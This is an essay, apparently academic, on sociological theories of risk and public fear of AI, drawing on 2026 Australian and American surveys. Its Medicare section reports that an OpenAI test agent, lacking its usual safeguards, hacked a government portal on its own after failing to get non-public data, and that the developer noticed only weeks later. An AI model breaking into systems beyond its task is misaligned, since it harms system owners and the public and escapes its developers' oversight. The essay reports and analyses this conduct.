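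The collages effectively make AI's hidden environmental harm visible, but they don't show how large it is. One includes a poem that combines phrases about AI's environmental impact with the words of Australians who had lived through bushfires and floods. Data centres add to emissions, but the poem cannot show how much they contributed to any of those disasters, or how their emissions compare with those from cars or cattle. The critics' language is also no more neutral than the industry's, since "parasitic" steers people's feelings just as "magical" does.

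Lupton also criticises pictures of AI. She was inspired by Better Images of AI, a project that asks image makers to avoid "fanciful and misleading stereotypes". The stereotypes she lists include humanoid robots, glowing accounts of magical powers, and AI "as a powerful entity that can control humans". The project prefers handmade images that show the technology in everyday life and in real places. Lupton does not explain what is wrong with the image of a controlling entity in particular. Judging by the rest of the booklet, she would probably say that it distracts from the companies, workers and power stations that AI depends on.

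Lupton continued this work in June 2026 with a talk on resisting generative AI, based on a forthcoming book called *Generative AI: Critical Perspectives*. According to the abstract from CREDS (2026), an Australian centre for research on education in a digital society, the talk would discuss how theory, governance and community action can combat "the AI con". The abstract lists effects on education, intimate relationships, work, medicine and public health, geopolitics and the natural world. "Con" is a fair word for publicity that hides the harm a product does to other people. It is less helpful for judging what the systems can do, because a company may profit from a true claim about its product.

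Neither the booklet nor the abstract mentions human extinction or the possibility that an AI system could escape its developers' control, though Lupton may have discussed these elsewhere. Her remark about the "powerful entity" concerns stock images and popular culture, so it should not be taken as an answer to either risk. A picture of a robot overlord can misrepresent today's chatbots, but that does not show what more capable systems might do.

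Lupton's more-than-human approach does not settle the question either, but it suggests a different way to ask it. If no technology acts alone, an AI system has power only through the people who train it, the servers that run it and the institutions that give it access to money, files or machinery. A lone machine mind seizing control then looks like the wrong picture. But a combination of people and machines can also produce results that none of the people chose, and it may be harder to stop if many institutions have come to rely on it. This is an inference from Lupton's framework that she does not draw in the booklet.

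## What the three explanations imply about public fear of AI

In June 2026 an AI system acted outside its developers' control, on a small scale, in Lupton's own country, Australia. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own. The agent broke into a website holding statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the government found out only in September. The three perspectives draw attention to different parts of the incident: whom people blamed, who knew about the danger, and what monitoring followed. This reading is inferred from Lupton's framework and is not her own analysis.

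### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI had sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached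 patient records or personal information.

Douglas would have asked whom people blamed for the incident, and the official descriptions give different answers. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", which is a fault in the government's server. The Prime Minister's media release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), blamed the agent, describing "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. A government review then suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. By then OpenAI was accepting much of the blame. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

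The reaction was also much larger than the damage. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable". Douglas's theory could explain the reaction by the boundary the agent had crossed, since a foreign company's software had entered an institution that Australians prize and trust. But Albanese himself gave a simpler explanation, which is that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. People take near misses seriously in aviation too. The government also didn't put all the blame on outsiders. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it told its own departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems. The case is consistent with Douglas's theory but gives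 little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation.

Beck's theory better explains who controlled knowledge of the danger. The breach happened 83 days before OpenAI's email. For most of that time even OpenAI seems not to have known, and for the last 29 days the company knew and the government did not. Australians had no way of detecting the problem themselves. The government then controlled what the public could learn by publishing the review's 18 recommendations but withholding the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the report showed that Australia had very good cybersecurity and that people should feel "an enormous sense of confidence" about it, but the public could not check his account against the full report.

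The breach was much less like Beck's dangers in another respect, because existing institutions could deal with it. Within five days of the email, Services Australia had confirmed the flaw and was fixing it. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". Kwon had an interest in making the incident sound ordinary, but a prompt phone call to the right office would have prevented much of the delay.

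Writers on governmentality would expect the monitoring that followed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover "reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems". One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of "misaligned behaviour", meaning an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. A reporting threshold creates a new category of event, and someone at each company will have to decide what belongs in it. The government also plans an AI safety regulator and independent testing of models. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has promised closer monitoring of training.

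So the company is learning to supervise itself, much as the dieters in the invented health campaign did. But nobody threatened the dieters, whereas the planned regulator could impose "significant penalties", an old-fashioned way of making someone obey. The duty also falls on a powerful company instead of on ordinary citizens.

### What recent surveys found

Australians were wary of AI before they heard about the breach. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, 64% said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the reverse, according to Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll. The share choosing the risks had risen 12 points since 2024, when the institute last asked, and the pattern held across age groups, education levels and incomes.

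A University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, part of a 2025 project, asked more about institutions. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

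For the third Australian study, *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (July 2026), the Australian National University worked with Google to survey more than 3,500 adults. It found that 48.6% had used generative AI at least once, and that 79.4% were concerned or very concerned about its use in politics. Their concerns included misinformation and leaks of sensitive political data. Younger people, graduates and residents of capital cities used generative AI much more than others. Since the Lowy poll found the young and the educated about as worried as everyone else, using AI does not seem to reassure people much. Asking the same people about both their use of AI and their worries about it would be a better test.

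American pollsters have asked more directly about extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

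If Douglas's theory is right, groups with different ways of life should fear different things. The best evidence comes from the United States, where 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44% (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

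But liberals and conservatives also lived differently in 2023, when they were about equally worried, so something must have changed since then. Perhaps liberals came to associate AI with companies or politicians they already disliked, though the YouGov figures do not test this. The theory also explains only the 17-point gap, not why 44% of conservatives worry too. The even spread of concern in the Lowy poll is a weaker objection, since age, education and income do not measure what Douglas meant by grid and group.

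Beck would have expected worry to cross class lines, as it does in the Lowy poll, and people to distrust the companies that produce the danger. The American trend would be harder for him to explain. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI had become far more capable. The survey question does not measure how strongly people feel, so some who were mildly concerned in 2023 may be very concerned now. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Worry about jobs fits what Tulloch and Lupton's interviewees said better than it fits Beck's idea that new dangers would displace the old conflicts over income and work.

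If the governmentality explanation is right, people should regard AI as something they must learn to handle. A survey by the Australian National University found some support for this, as majorities said that a lack of training or skills, privacy concerns or fear of relying on AI too much limited their own use. However, 66.2% held the government responsible for governing generative AI and 48.1% wanted an independent authority to do it, with some choosing both. Most respondents therefore did not think that individuals should deal with the problem alone. A defender of the theory could reply that wanting a regulator is itself a way of accepting government through risk, but then it is hard to think of a survey result that would count against the theory.

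### Is the public wrong about the odds?

Psychologists and officials often treat public fear as a mistake about probabilities, which better information would correct. The sociological account holds that people are mainly judging who has power over them and whether those people deserve trust. The surveys contain some evidence for both views.

One question in Noetel's survey helps separate the three explanations because it included the probabilities. The researchers asked whether people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and 80% said they would. About half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human life. These people may be too cautious, but they can't have been overestimating the risk, because the researchers had told them what it was. However, they gave up nothing by supporting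 a delay in a survey, and a patient waiting for a new drug might answer differently.

The correct number is also unclear. Noetel reports estimates of 2% to 12% by 2100 from forecasters who have done well in prediction tournaments, and 2% to 25% from AI researchers and company heads. A 5% chance of catastrophe falls within both ranges, so someone worried by it is not contradicting the experts.

Some people do rate the danger higher than most experts. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If "likely" means more than an even chance, these voters' estimates are well above the top of Noetel's ranges, which cover catastrophes in general, not just extinction.

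Trust and probability are also less separate than the dispute suggests, because most people cannot inspect an AI system and have to judge it partly by its makers' conduct. OpenAI took 29 days to report a breach it already knew about, which is a reason to expect it to report the next one slowly. The Cumbrian sheep farmers reasoned in much the same way about government scientists. Distrust misleads people only when they take it too far. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* reports growing distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI and ranks a hardware chain first for trust. But a company's bad reputation does not make its product harmful, and even a trusted company can make a dangerous one by accident.

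An experiment could show how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could give everyone the same estimate of the danger but tell some that it came from an AI company and others that it came from a public body they trust. If only the estimate mattered, both groups should be equally worried.

### Fixed questions and open discussion

How much fear researchers find depends a good deal on how they ask. The Lowy poll offered two answers, and 98% of people picked one of them. A JWS Research survey in August 2026, which Pearlman cites, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure. "Risk or opportunity" is a vaguer question than Lowy's comparison of risks and benefits, but it still seems likely that many of the people in Lowy's 64% have mixed feelings.

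Jain's poll shows that a stated belief may matter little in practice. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, so roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI that highly had some other reason.

Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Someone can be frightened of extinction and still put rent and medical bills first, particularly if no candidate seems able to do anything about AI. But the result suggests that the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll includes many people who seldom think about the subject unless a pollster raises it.

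Lupton's research methods have the opposite fault: people may not mention a danger they have had no reason to think about, as happened in her Sydney focus groups. An open discussion of AI would show which dangers come to mind first and how people connect them with their jobs, children or past dealings with officials. Few people would probably mention extinction, but this would not prove that they dismiss it. Similarly, people in Tulloch and Lupton's interviews rarely raised environmental worries, which did not prove that they thought pollution harmless.

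Small groups also cannot show how common a fear is or whether it is growing. To find out, pollsters have to ask a large sample the same question repeatedly, as Lowy and Pew do. They would learn most by asking open questions first, recording what people say unprompted, then asking about extinction and comparing the two sets of answers.

### Does a social explanation make the danger unreal?

Douglas said that the dangers are real and that her subject was how people politicize them. She was answering the objection that a sociological account of fear is a polite way of calling it imaginary. People who worry about AI may raise the same objection, and her answer applies there as well.

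Her reply is right as a matter of logic. A liberal may worry about AI mainly because other liberals do and still be correct. But a social explanation does weaken one argument for the danger, the argument that so many people can't be wrong. The rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the danger is not real)

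Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then reads that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival. If films, party politics and dislike of technology companies would have produced about the same figure whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 19. In that case, the poll shows what Americans think but provides hardly any evidence about AI.

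For the same reason, Lupton's framework cannot be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Sociologists of risk study what people say, whom they accuse and how institutions respond. Estimating that chance also requires knowing what future systems will be able to do, what they will try to do, and whether the available controls will work. Two societies could have identical arguments about AI even if only one of them was building systems it could control.

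The framework can contribute to one part of the estimate. In simplified form:

chance of catastrophe = chance that a system acts in a way that could cause one × chance that nobody stops it in time

The Medicare documents are relevant to the second term. They show that a company took almost two months to notice a breach and that a warning went to a public inbox. A sociologist who studied why this happened might learn how institutions miss warnings, and Beck's theory would be particularly useful for deciding where to look. Nobody can learn the first term that way, and it is much harder to check than the hospital's needle injuries. Ten years without a catastrophe would not show that the chance had been zero, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the forecast.

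### Experts, companies and critics

If social life shapes the public's fears, it also shapes everyone else's judgements of risk, and the AI companies are the clearest example. Pearlman describes OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as trying to win public acceptance in Australia for their data centres and research labs. Kwon told the inquiry that AI is powerful and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He may be sincere, but such statements also help a company look responsible and its product look important. Anthropic's witness said his firm would have told the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which made the fault seem to be one company's rather than the industry's.

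Experts have interests too. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, responded to the government's plans by calling for capability requirements for people who test AI models. The demand is sensible, and meeting it would also raise the standing of some of the society's members.

Noetel's choice of comparison is also a judgement. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that even a conservative expert assessment puts the risk 4,000 times higher. Multiplying aviation's roughly 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about five full airliners crashing every day, which is his opening image. But the aviation figure comes from counting crashes, while the AI figure spreads a forecast of a possible catastrophe over time, so it is misleading to call this the risk Australians "currently"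 face. The comparison does convey how large the risk from a small chance of an enormous disaster can be. A different expert might have compared AI with climate change or nuclear weapons, and readers would have come away with a different sense of what to do about it.

One can examine Lupton in the same way, though this too is an inference. When she writes of "Big AI Tech" and "the AI con", she places the danger in large corporations and the virtue among activists, artists and communities. Douglas and Wildavsky saw the same pattern in environmental groups. Lupton is also a university researcher who writes for a living, and generative AI threatens to reduce the value of that work. Researchers who warn of extinction have a corresponding interest, because their funding and influence tend to grow with the perceived danger. None of this shows that anybody is wrong, since claims such as how much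 electricity data centres use can be checked by measurement, whatever Lupton's motives are.

Her interests may still have affected what she notices. A critic who expects AI companies to exaggerate has a reason to treat talk of uncontrollable systems as more publicity. The Medicare agent does not fit that expectation well. It broke into a government website without anyone at OpenAI telling it to, and the news only embarrassed the company, though the agent was nothing like the robot overlord in the stock pictures she dislikes. Her more-than-human approach handles the case better than the language of a con does, because the breach required an agent without its usual safeguards, a flawed government server, and a company that was not watching closely enough to notice at the time.
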